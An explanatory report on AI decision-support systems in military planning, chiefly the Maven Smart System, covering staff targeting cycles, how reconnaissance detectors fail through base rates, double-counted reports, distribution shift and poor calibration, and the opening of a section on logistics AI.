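# AI decision support in military planning: speed, opacity and the failures of logistics and reconnaissance systems

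## What is an AI decision-support system?

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data, analyses it with AI and gives people information or recommendations to use in making decisions. Armed forces use such systems to merge sensor data, identify objects in imagery, plan supply and maintenance, and draft operational plans. The main American system is the Maven Smart System (Maven), built by the software company Palantir and also bought by NATO. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, before the war with Iran, and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

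Computer aids to military decisions are much older than Maven. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when people had to write their intricate decision trees by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of examples, so they can be used on material that is very hard to write rules for, such as drone video or intercepted speech.

### The work of a military staff

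The commander of a large force bases decisions on the work of a staff. Staff officers collect reports from units and sensors and keep a shared map of where friendly and enemy forces are, called the common operating picture. They draft courses of action, which are candidate plans that state which forces do what, when and with what means. They turn the commander's choice into written orders and make sure that fuel, ammunition and spare parts reach the units that will need them.

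Much of this runs on fixed cycles, such as the 72-hour cycle that US doctrine sets for planned air attacks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the steps. Staff spend the first 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into priorities, then about a day developing and ranking a list of targets. Over a further 30 hours, which partly overlap with that day, they match each target with a weapon, each weapon with an aircraft, and each aircraft with a crew, escorts and a refuelling tanker, repeating the process when a match does not work. They spend six more hours writing the Air Tasking Order, which sets out every air mission for a 24-hour period. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the study's two authors saw General Tommy Franks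 grow frustrated with it when a couple of dozen suddenly urgent targets had to wait three or four days.

Air tasking is one form of the targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain. The cycle runs from finding a possible target through checking, approval and attack to assessing the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps carries it out. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. A force's tempo is the rate at which it completes rounds of observing, deciding and acting. American officers usually picture each round as Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Decision-support software helps with observing and orienting by assembling a picture from scattered data, and with deciding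 by proposing and ranking courses of action.

Military sensors eventually produced more data than staffs could review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Precise figures on the military backlog are not public, so CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Many sensors also stored data in their own formats, so analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing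 it, though this was his recollection rather than a measurement. The complaint is common, and Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told an audience in Brussels in 2026 that "we're drowning with data", as the defence association AFCEA reported.

### Six functions

Researchers have not settled on a definition of these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a working one, under which an AI decision-support system performs all six of these functions:

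| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds in near real time and links it in one store | Sensor reports, imagery, unit positions, weather, supply status, social media |
| Generate | Produces information from that store to suit one user's role | Shows a supply planner which units will probably run short of ammunition first |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An officer on watch sets up a screen for one assigned task |
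| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow from a decision | Formats and sends a fire order after a person has approved it |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | Removes material that an ally has no clearance to see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Reads the status of artillery units from the Army's fire-control software |

Only "generate" looks much like what most people mean by AI. The rest is mostly data handling, which the authors consider the hard part. They studied two possible uses, air tasking and supplying ammunition to artillery, and concluded that writing the software would be less of an obstacle than getting the data, much of which individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets. Where data is available, the systems tend to grow, because more data supports better tools, the tools make the data easier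 to use, and users then ask for more sources.

The definition is demanding, but Wood and colleagues also count much narrower products as decision support, including a facial-recognition service that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine and a program from the company Primer that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. These tools only inform a decision. The terms "automate" and "interface" cover what a system like Maven does next. Once a person has approved a strike, the software passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own system, so nobody has to retype them. Retyping was slow and introduced mistakes, but it also meant that one more person read the order.

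### Four kinds of software in one product

An AI decision-support system puts several kinds of software behind a single screen, though they have little in common technically. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another, so people should say which system they mean instead of saying "AI". For military planning, it helps to distinguish four kinds.

*Computer vision* models find objects in images and video. Developers train them on pictures that people have labelled. Maven's developers used millions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The model outputs a detection, which is a report that an object of a given kind is present, usually with a confidence score. Sensor fusion then combines reports from several sensors or sources, such as video, radar and intercepted signals, into one estimate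 of what is where.

*Predictive models* use past records to estimate something not yet observed, such as when an engine part will fail. The records might cover engine temperatures, structural loads, exposure to weather and earlier repairs. US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the other American commands. During the Iran war, it had tools that used data on munitions already fired to anticipate demand, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relays an interview with one of the command's officials. These forecasts assume that the future will resemble the records, which is risky in war.

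*Optimisation* software searches many possible assignments for the one that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. Parcel companies schedule deliveries this way, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar methods would suit the allocation of aircraft to missions. Such software does not have to learn from data. Even when it calculates correctly, its answer can be useless if a unit reported the wrong stock of shells.

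*Language models*, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. Their developers train them on books, web pages and computer code, which makes them far more general than a model that only recognises vehicles. In Maven they answer questions in plain English and work through uploaded documents, and a former technology chief of the programme has said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. One Transportation Command tool picked out and summarised State Department cables that might affect access to bases or airspace. Anthropic's model Claude supplied these functions when the Iran war began, though a contract dispute with the Pentagon has since put its place in doubt. Researchers at CSET warn that the characteristic danger of language models is that they state falsehoods confidently and invent justifications for them.

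Users rarely encounter the four separately. In one of Palantir's published examples, detections from a drone's sensors go to a language-model agent, which then recommends next steps. Two models have processed the image before the officer reads the recommendation, so any detection error reaches the officer in well-written text.

### From a detection to an order

Public demonstrations and the accounts of CSIS and Probasco make it possible to follow one user through Maven.

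An intelligence analyst works from a digital map. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number is now considerably higher. When a vision model detects a possible target in satellite or drone video, a yellow box appears around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The analyst checks the image and confirms or corrects the label.

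If the label stands, the object becomes a candidate target, and people have to decide whether they may lawfully attack it and how it ranks against the other candidates. A user who selects it can see which aircraft, missiles or guns are in the area and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval in the same software. After approval, the order goes to the firing unit. The user watches the strike's effect through surveillance feeds, and analysts store their damage assessment in the system, where it can inform the next round of targeting.

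Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Putting it on one screen removes a lot of drudgery. But a demonstration only shows which steps the software supports. It doesn't show how long an analyst looks at the image before confirming the label, or how much a commander sees before approving the strike. Those depend on the unit and on how many other requests are waiting.

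### Where autonomous weapons begin

A decision-support system leaves a person to decide which targets to engage, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages them without human input at the time. This distinction depends little on how sophisticated the technology is. In the 1980s the United States already fielded Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that could fire on incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. Maven uses far more capable AI but requires human approval. The same vision model could in principle be used in either kind of system.

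Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. This describes a procedure but doesn't establish how much of the deciding the human does. On this point, Wood and colleagues worry more about software that recommends targets than about software that only processes intelligence, because a recommendation lets people offload the moral weight of the choice while still formally making it, and the way it appears on the screen can incline them to accept it.

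The boundary between decision support and command can also be unclear. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) called a platform for sharing intelligence and one for commanding forces "two fundamentally different things", and thought that Maven could become a command platform now that the Pentagon is making it permanent.

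### Maven from 2017 to late 2026

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Cukor in charge of it. The team first worked on drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI, and Palantir replaced it. "Maven" now refers both to a wider Pentagon programme, which includes producing vision models, and to the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people work with the results.

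Engineers and soldiers developed the Maven platform at the 18th Airborne Corps. A first trial in August 2020 did not go especially well. They then revised the software in 90-day rounds, each ending in an exercise that quickly showed whether the changes had worked. By 2022, the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. Probasco found that about 20 people there could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, a finding that did much to make the system well known.

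Palantir's May 2024 contract for Maven was worth $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status was mainly useful as a signal to the armed services to take on training and maintenance. She was not sure it would help Maven, since she thought the system had grown so fast because it had very little structure.

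NATO finalised its purchase of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, Janes reported. NATO's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It runs models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and more will be added. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan cites Colonel David as saying that developers added more than 50 applications during 2025 and that NATO keeps its data on its own servers.

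In the US Marine Corps, Maven went from a restricted tool to a general one in about a year. The service's *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) limited the licence to listed commands, on the military's secret-level network. In June 2026 the service told all units to file their operational situation reports, the regular accounts of what a unit is doing, through an app inside Maven from 7 July (DefenseScoop, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence on 1 October then opened Maven to every command, including reserves, on any network its members may use. About 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before a training summit in August. The reporting rule may matter more than the licence, because a unit that files its reports through Maven needs it for routine work as well as for finding targets.

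Maven is replacing older tools as it spreads. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley said in September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Logistics lags behind targeting, however. The same month, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but conceded that the department was not good at integrating logistics and supply-chain data, which it would need for a war of several months. Transportation Command did build about 33 small applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the war, according to one of its officials, and about half are still in use.

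Other armed forces have their own systems. Ukraine has adopted Delta, which combines intelligence from many sources. Israel has used Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which ranks people. China is experimenting with AI decision support for tactical and strategic decisions.

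## How does reconnaissance AI work, and how does it fail?

Reconnaissance software turns images and signals into a map of what is where. In a system like Maven, several programs process the data in turn, so a mistake in one becomes input for the next. In a hypothetical example, an area holds 10,000 vehicles, including 100 missile launchers, and a commander wants to find the launchers.

### From an image to a symbol on the map

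Reconnaissance AI starts with a photograph, a video frame, an intercepted signal or a radar image. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. People need training to read SAR images, in which a truck appears as a patch of bright points with a shadow behind it.

A vision model then searches the image for objects. Its developers ran it on labelled examples and adjusted its internal numbers until the outputs matched the labels, so it identifies a launcher by whatever pixel patterns happened to separate launchers from everything else, not by a written definition. Bad labels therefore cause lasting errors in the model. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that the project first used volunteers from the armed services as labellers. They were inconsistent,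 and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

The model outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("launcher") and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. Many of the scores are low, so developers or users set a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. A low threshold finds more launchers but also mislabels more fuel trucks as launchers. The right setting depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss, which varies by location. Manson often heard the argument that a mistaken shot does less harm at sea, where it hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians.

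Next the software has to decide which reports describe the same object. Two reports of a launcher at positions 200 metres apart could mean one launcher that moved, one whose position was recorded inaccurately, or two launchers. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software aboard a satellite that pairs ships in images taken at different times. Matching by position alone risked false matches even in moderate traffic, but adding each ship's size filtered these out. In crowded water off Khor Fakkan in the United Arab Emirates, so many ships were not broadcasting their identity that the team could not confirm the algorithm's pairs. Errors in an image's geographic position also disrupted the matching. A mismatch can make one launcher appear as two on the map, or merge reports of two vehicles so that they seem to confirm each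 other.

Tracking continuously matches detections of the same object across video frames. Maven's first field trial, in Somalia, showed why this is needed, according to Manson's account in an interview by Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The algorithms assessed each frame separately, so the box around an object flickered as the model detected it in one frame and missed it in the next. They also put boxes on nearly everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. A tracker predicts where an object should be in the next frame and links the nearest detection to it, which bridges short gaps in detection. It can still lose the object, or swap two similar vehicles that pass close together. On small uncrewed boats, spray on the camera lens sometimes made Maven's algorithms lose a ship.

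Fusion combines all the data attached to one object into a single estimate, which the display shows. Maven's map also highlights significant changes in objects' locations, which can indicate a new base, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A former technology chief of the programme, cited by CSIS, says that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. If many of the detections are false, the patterns may be false too.

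### What one detection is worth

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real launchers that it detects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly reports as launchers. *Precision* is the share of its detections that really are launchers. An officer looking at a yellow box on the map needs to know the precision, which depends on how common launchers are as well as on the first two numbers.

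Suppose that sensitivity is 90 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, which sounds good. The software then sorts the 10,000 vehicles like this:

| | Reported as launcher | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All vehicles | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 detections are launchers, a precision of 15 percent. False detections outnumber correct ones because 5 percent of the many other vehicles is more than 90 percent of the few launchers. Yet the software classifies 95 percent of all the vehicles correctly, since it passes over 9,405 that are not launchers. A program that never reported a launcher would classify 99 percent correctly. An accuracy figure of 95 percent is therefore close to worthless on its own for judging how well software finds rare objects.

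The detector is useful despite its low precision, because it cuts the search from 10,000 vehicles to 585 and keeps 90 of the 100 launchers. That saves analysts a lot of work if they then examine the 585, but treating each one as a target would be disastrous, since 495 of them are not launchers. If a stricter threshold lowered sensitivity to 70 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent, the software would report 70 launchers and about 50 other vehicles. Precision would rise to about 59 percent, but the software would miss 30 launchers.

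Precision also depends on how common launchers are where the detector is used. With the original settings, about 95 percent of detections would be correct at a depot where half of the vehicles are launchers. Developers often test on sets that contain a much higher share of targets than the real world does, so precision will be lower in the field than in the test.

### What a second report adds

A standard way to combine reports is to work in odds. Before any report, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that report from a launcher divided by the chance of getting it from some other vehicle. For this detector the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

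new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 …

One detection brings the odds that an object is a launcher to 18 to 99, which is the same 15 percent as in the table. If a second sensor of the same quality also reports a launcher, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds become 324 to 99, or about 77 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since the second sensor would also flag 81 of the 90 launchers but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. Armed forces want to merge many sensors because two mediocre sources can be worth more than one good one.

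The calculation assumes that the reports are independent. Suppose a drone's detection goes into a unit's situation report, an intelligence summary repeats it, and both documents enter the system. The second report is then a copy of the first. It was certain to agree with the first, whether the first was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimated probability.

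| Evidence about one vehicle | Odds of a launcher | Correct probability | Probability if the software treats every report as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| One detection | 18 to 99 | 15% | 15% |
| Two independent detections | 324 to 99 | 77% | 77% |
| One detection and a copy of it | 18 to 99 | 15% | 77% |
| One detection and two copies | 18 to 99 | 15% | 98% |

Software that doesn't detect the copying will show a 77 percent probability of being a launcher for each vehicle in a group where only 15 percent are launchers. A second copy will raise that figure to 98 percent, even though nothing has changed on the ground.

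Large systems can double-count evidence in many ways. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want decision-support software to accept new data streams even during an operation, and they count briefings and military chat among its sources. In Ukraine, according to Hendrix's summary of Manson's book, Maven received an alert every time a member of the public posted a missile explosion. Ten people can film one explosion, and thousands can repost the clip. Provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, when, and who changed it, protects against double counting. People told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data so that others can trace it. The tags should help a great deal, provided they stay attached when an officer paraphrases a report or a language model condenses five reports into a paragraph.

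Reports can also be partly dependent, which is harder to detect than copying. Two vision models that process the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake. So do two models trained on the same pictures, even if they run on different sensors. The correct probability then lies between 15 and 77 percent, and finding it requires measuring how often the two models fail together.

### Away from the training data

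The example so far has assumed that the detector keeps its 90 percent sensitivity everywhere, but real detectors do not. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and a model is *brittle* if a modest shift makes its performance drop sharply. The American advocacy group ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. The software has no bug in such a case.

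Maven's algorithms lost accuracy more than once when they were used in new environments. Their early training data came largely from the Middle East. When the team used them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent and recovered only after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the models.

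The most quoted figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which says the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times attributes the figures to the Pentagon's own data and adds that Maven's rate dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Neither account describes the test images or gives a false-alarm rate, so the figures don't establish Maven's precision. The comparison with people also needs some caution, because Manson says that Maven's team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also considered the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than any analyst and pass on what it finds for a person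 to check.

A change of scenery may do so much harm because networks learn to recognize the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this explanation by blacking out the vehicles in MSTAR, the standard radar benchmark, which contains ten types of military vehicle. With the full pictures, a modern network names the right type 99 percent of the time. When a large square covered the middle of every picture in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground, a network was still right 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground evidently differs enough between vehicle types to identify them. Researchers have known this about MSTAR for about twenty years, and Shaya found the same shortcut in a newer and much larger dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, where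 accuracy without the vehicle was 63 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

Such a shortcut works only as long as the ground stays the same. Shaya trained the network on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it among factories, city streets and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training settings and 22.8 percent in the new ones. Masking the background raised accuracy in the new settings to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading the network. But masking recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from the strip of ground that the mask left around each vehicle, and some from changes in how the vehicle looks.

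Extra training on radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 of them, relied more on the background than a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and it scored 16.8 percent in the new settings. Shaya suspects that the pre-training teaches a model to represent terrain texture well, but did not test this. The study used only one training recipe per model. Its images were already cropped to one vehicle each, so it tested how well software tells vehicles apart but not how well it finds them.

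Viewing angle also affects recognition. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, as can a turned turret, different equipment or another surface material. Shaya measured the effect of angle by training on images taken at some downward angles and testing at others, always with the same number of images. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the images over more angles did not help.

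### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

The best-known military example of brittleness also came from a change of angle. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described it in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. The testers then had it search for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 percent.

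Simpson was describing a test, though people often retell the story as a failure in the field. Air Force Times, for instance, places it in "real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show how much each contributed. Both percentages are Simpson's spoken approximations, and Defense One does not say how many images the test included. The account is good evidence that a large failure of this kind happened, but it gives little indication of how large such failures usually are.

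Simpson found the system's 90 percent confidence more worrying than its 25 percent accuracy, and he was probably right. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. Among detections with a score of 0.9, a well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten. Users can work with a poor but well-calibrated model because they can check the detections with low scores. When a model is wrong at high confidence, its wrong detections pass the confidence threshold along with the correct ones.

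Distribution shift is one cause of poor calibration, because the developers matched scores to outcomes on data that no longer resembles the input. A change in base rates is another, and it can occur even when the images look exactly the same. If developers calibrated the scores at the depot, where half of the vehicles are launchers, a detection scored at about 95 percent would have only a 15 percent chance of being correct in the wider area.

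Fusion then multiplies the error. Suppose snow cuts the detector's sensitivity from 90 to 30 percent and leaves its false-alarm rate at 5 percent. The true likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 6. Two independent detections should now give a probability of about 27 percent, but software that still uses the old ratio will display 77 percent. The gap is wider if snow also raises the false-alarm rate. To calculate the probability correctly, the people who run the system would have to know how the detector performs in today's weather, but they usually know only how it performed on a test set.

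### Rare objects

Launchers are rare in training data because they are rare on the ground. Defense One points out that a driverless-car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, while the Pentagon cannot easily get pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle. Even plentiful data may all be of one type, such as overhead imagery. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images derived from real ones, but Shaya notes that simulated and measured radar images still differ.

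Recognition software can mislabel an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar one instead of marking it as unknown. Shaya tested a situation that any force with an incomplete image library would face. Of the 40 vehicle types, 30 had training images at the test angle and 10 did not. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those ten was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no type had images at the test angle, so a more complete library made the missing vehicles harder to recognise. The network labelled almost 90 percent of their images as one of the other 30 types. It had apparently learned to associate the look of steep-angle images with the types it had seen at that angle.

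Accuracy was 69 percent on the 30 covered types, so a user would have some reason to trust the software at that angle. In the invented case, a new model of launcher with few images on file would probably appear on the map as a familiar truck. The system always has the angle from which a sensor took an image. As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests that it calculate how far that angle is from the nearest library image of each candidate type and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

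### Darkness, blur and spray

Sensors can also deliver worse data than the model needs. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a small study by two authors at an American high school, measured the effect on software that searches drone pictures for missing people. They took two public sets of daylight images, added simulated smoke, dust, rain, floodwater, darkness and other disturbances, and ran three detectors on the altered images. They set each confidence threshold beforehand on clean images, as an operator in the field would have to, and did not adjust it afterwards.

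Simulated dusk, with about 4.5 percent of the original light, reduced sensitivity to zero for all three detectors on both sets. A measure that does not depend on the threshold showed the same collapse. In 300 real night photographs, the software found 2 of 759 people. Extra training on milder darkness recovered part of the loss in the simulation, but the improvement did not carry over to the real photographs. By contrast, the heaviest rain reduced the same detectors' sensitivity by at most 11 percent on one of the sets. Smoke and dust affected contrast almost equally, but one detector kept a sensitivity of 39 percent in smoke and only 6 percent in dust. How bad a picture looks to a person does not reliably predict how badly the software will do on it.

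These figures do not transfer directly to military drones, which often carry infrared cameras at night, or to Maven, which also draws on radar and infrared images. But the study does show a general problem with blank screens, which look the same whether or not the detector is working. In the invented case, when the working detector reports nothing, the chance that a vehicle is a launcher falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If darkness has disabled the detector, the chance stays at 1 percent.

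Performance sometimes degrades less severely. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three ship detectors on simulated satellite pictures with different levels of sharpness, noise and resolution. Small to moderate blur or noise caused no sudden breakdown. Accuracy generally fell when each pixel covered two metres of ground instead of one, and the detectors failed most consistently when severe blur and heavy noise occurred together. Together they did more harm than either did alone, so a test that varies one fault at a time can overstate how robust a detector is. Faults tend to occur together in war, for example when a damaged camera films through smoke.

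### Concealment, decoys and changed use

An opponent can create all of these conditions on purpose. Camouflage lowers sensitivity by making a launcher look less like the training examples, or by hiding it altogether. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective in large offensives against unhidden targets. This is one company director's estimate, but it fits the general pattern.

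Decoys raise the false-alarm rate in a way that defeats simple fusion. Suppose that 100 of the 9,900 other vehicles are decoys that set off either sensor as often as a real launcher does. Both sensors will then flag 81 launchers, 81 decoys and about 25 ordinary vehicles. The chance that a double detection is a launcher falls to 43 percent, but the formula still gives 77 percent because it assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. More sensors of the same kind will not help much, but a sensor that measures a property the decoys do not copy can restore most of the lost reliability.

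Correct recognition can sometimes still lead to a wrong conclusion, because a vision model classifies appearance. It can correctly classify a building as a two-storey block inside a walled compound, but the picture may not show whether soldiers or children use it, as in the strike on a school at Minab in Iran, where the coordinates reportedly rested on intelligence that nobody had updated. A milder version of this problem arose in Ukraine, where Maven's algorithms could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. A wrecked launcher may still count as a launcher, depending on how the developers defined the label.

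Better models and more cameras are not enough on their own to establish what a building is used for now. A second sensor that confirms the building's outline only raises the probability that the building is there. To learn its current use, analysts need other, recently dated evidence, such as who goes in and out or what a local website says.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Reconnaissance AI has plausibly improved somewhat since these failures. The 60 percent figure for Maven is at least two years old, and the failures in the Philippines and the early trouble in Ukraine are older. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, although it gives no detection figures. In Ukraine, retraining also worked once the right images were available.

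Research on vehicle detection supports the optimists. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), Panev, Jeon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory looked for weak spots in three detector designs. They trained each design separately on three collections of real pictures, then tested the nine models on 5,453 AI-generated aerial pictures of different landscapes, seasons and weather. All nine were weak on city scenes, and seven on industrial scenes. The researchers then added roughly 2,000 real pictures of each weak type to training sets at least ten times as large.

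Eight of the nine models improved. The largest gain raised one model's average precision, a score that summarises precision and sensitivity across all thresholds, from 81.6 to 95.0 percent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures made two of the three designs worse in most scenes, so the diagnosis mattered more than the number of pictures added. However, the main gains were measured on the artificial pictures, and all the images were colour views from directly overhead.

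Retraining has also become less laborious. Ordinarily, people have to draw a box around every vehicle in pictures of the new area. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that only requires people to mark whether each picture contains a vehicle. A generative model then produces artificial pictures of the new area with the boxes already in place. Across several pairs of regions, this raised average precision by 4 to 23 percent over a detector trained only on the old region. An armed force could photograph a likely theatre from orbit in peacetime and prepare its models this way, at least for common vehicles.

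General-purpose models might eventually remove the need for local training because they learn from a wide range of images. When Panev and colleagues used two of them to propose boxes around vehicles, human checkers accepted 58.5 percent of the combined proposals on the artificial pictures and 48 percent on real industrial scenes in Los Angeles. Both were small models from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best models available in late 2026.

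The scores above 90 percent are compatible with Shaya's 22.8 because the tasks differ. Panev's detectors only had to find vehicles in colour photographs, while Shaya's network had to identify which of 40 types a vehicle was from a radar image. The contrast suggests that the gap has narrowed more for detecting vehicles than for identifying their type, though the change of sensor may explain some of it. This is bad news for the commander in the invented case, because software now does well at finding the 10,000 vehicles, but the military value lies in picking out the 100.

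In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them, in preparation for a possible war over Taiwan. It has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. She also pointed out that retraining takes time. A force may not have that time in the opening days of a war, when it is most likely to meet equipment and conditions that its models have never processed.

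## How does logistics AI work, and how does it fail?

An army that finds targets faster also uses ammunition faster, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the quicker artillery process that Maven made possible to empty the guns' stocks unless resupply speeds up too. Many known failures of logistics software start with wrong data about the force's own trucks, shells and spare parts, although these should be easier to track than the targets of reconnaissance software because nobody on the force's own side is hiding them.

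Logistics AI forecasts what units will need, allocates stock and transport to meet that need, and predicts which equipment is about to fail. It uses predictive models for forecasting and failure prediction, and optimisation for allocation.

### Forecasting demand

A forecast usually combines past consumption with the plan for the coming days. Mishra (2026), in *Keeping Epic Fury alive*, quotes a US Navy official who said during the Iran war that a ship's company estimates its need for fuel, ordnance and spare parts from historical data and operational plans. For artillery, the simplest forecast is a multiplication.

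expected demand = number of guns × rounds per gun per day × days

Eight guns that each fire 25 rounds a day use 600 rounds in three days. The plan gives the number of guns and days, while past records give the rate of fire. A learned model can improve on a fixed rate by adjusting it to conditions such as the number of targets waiting.

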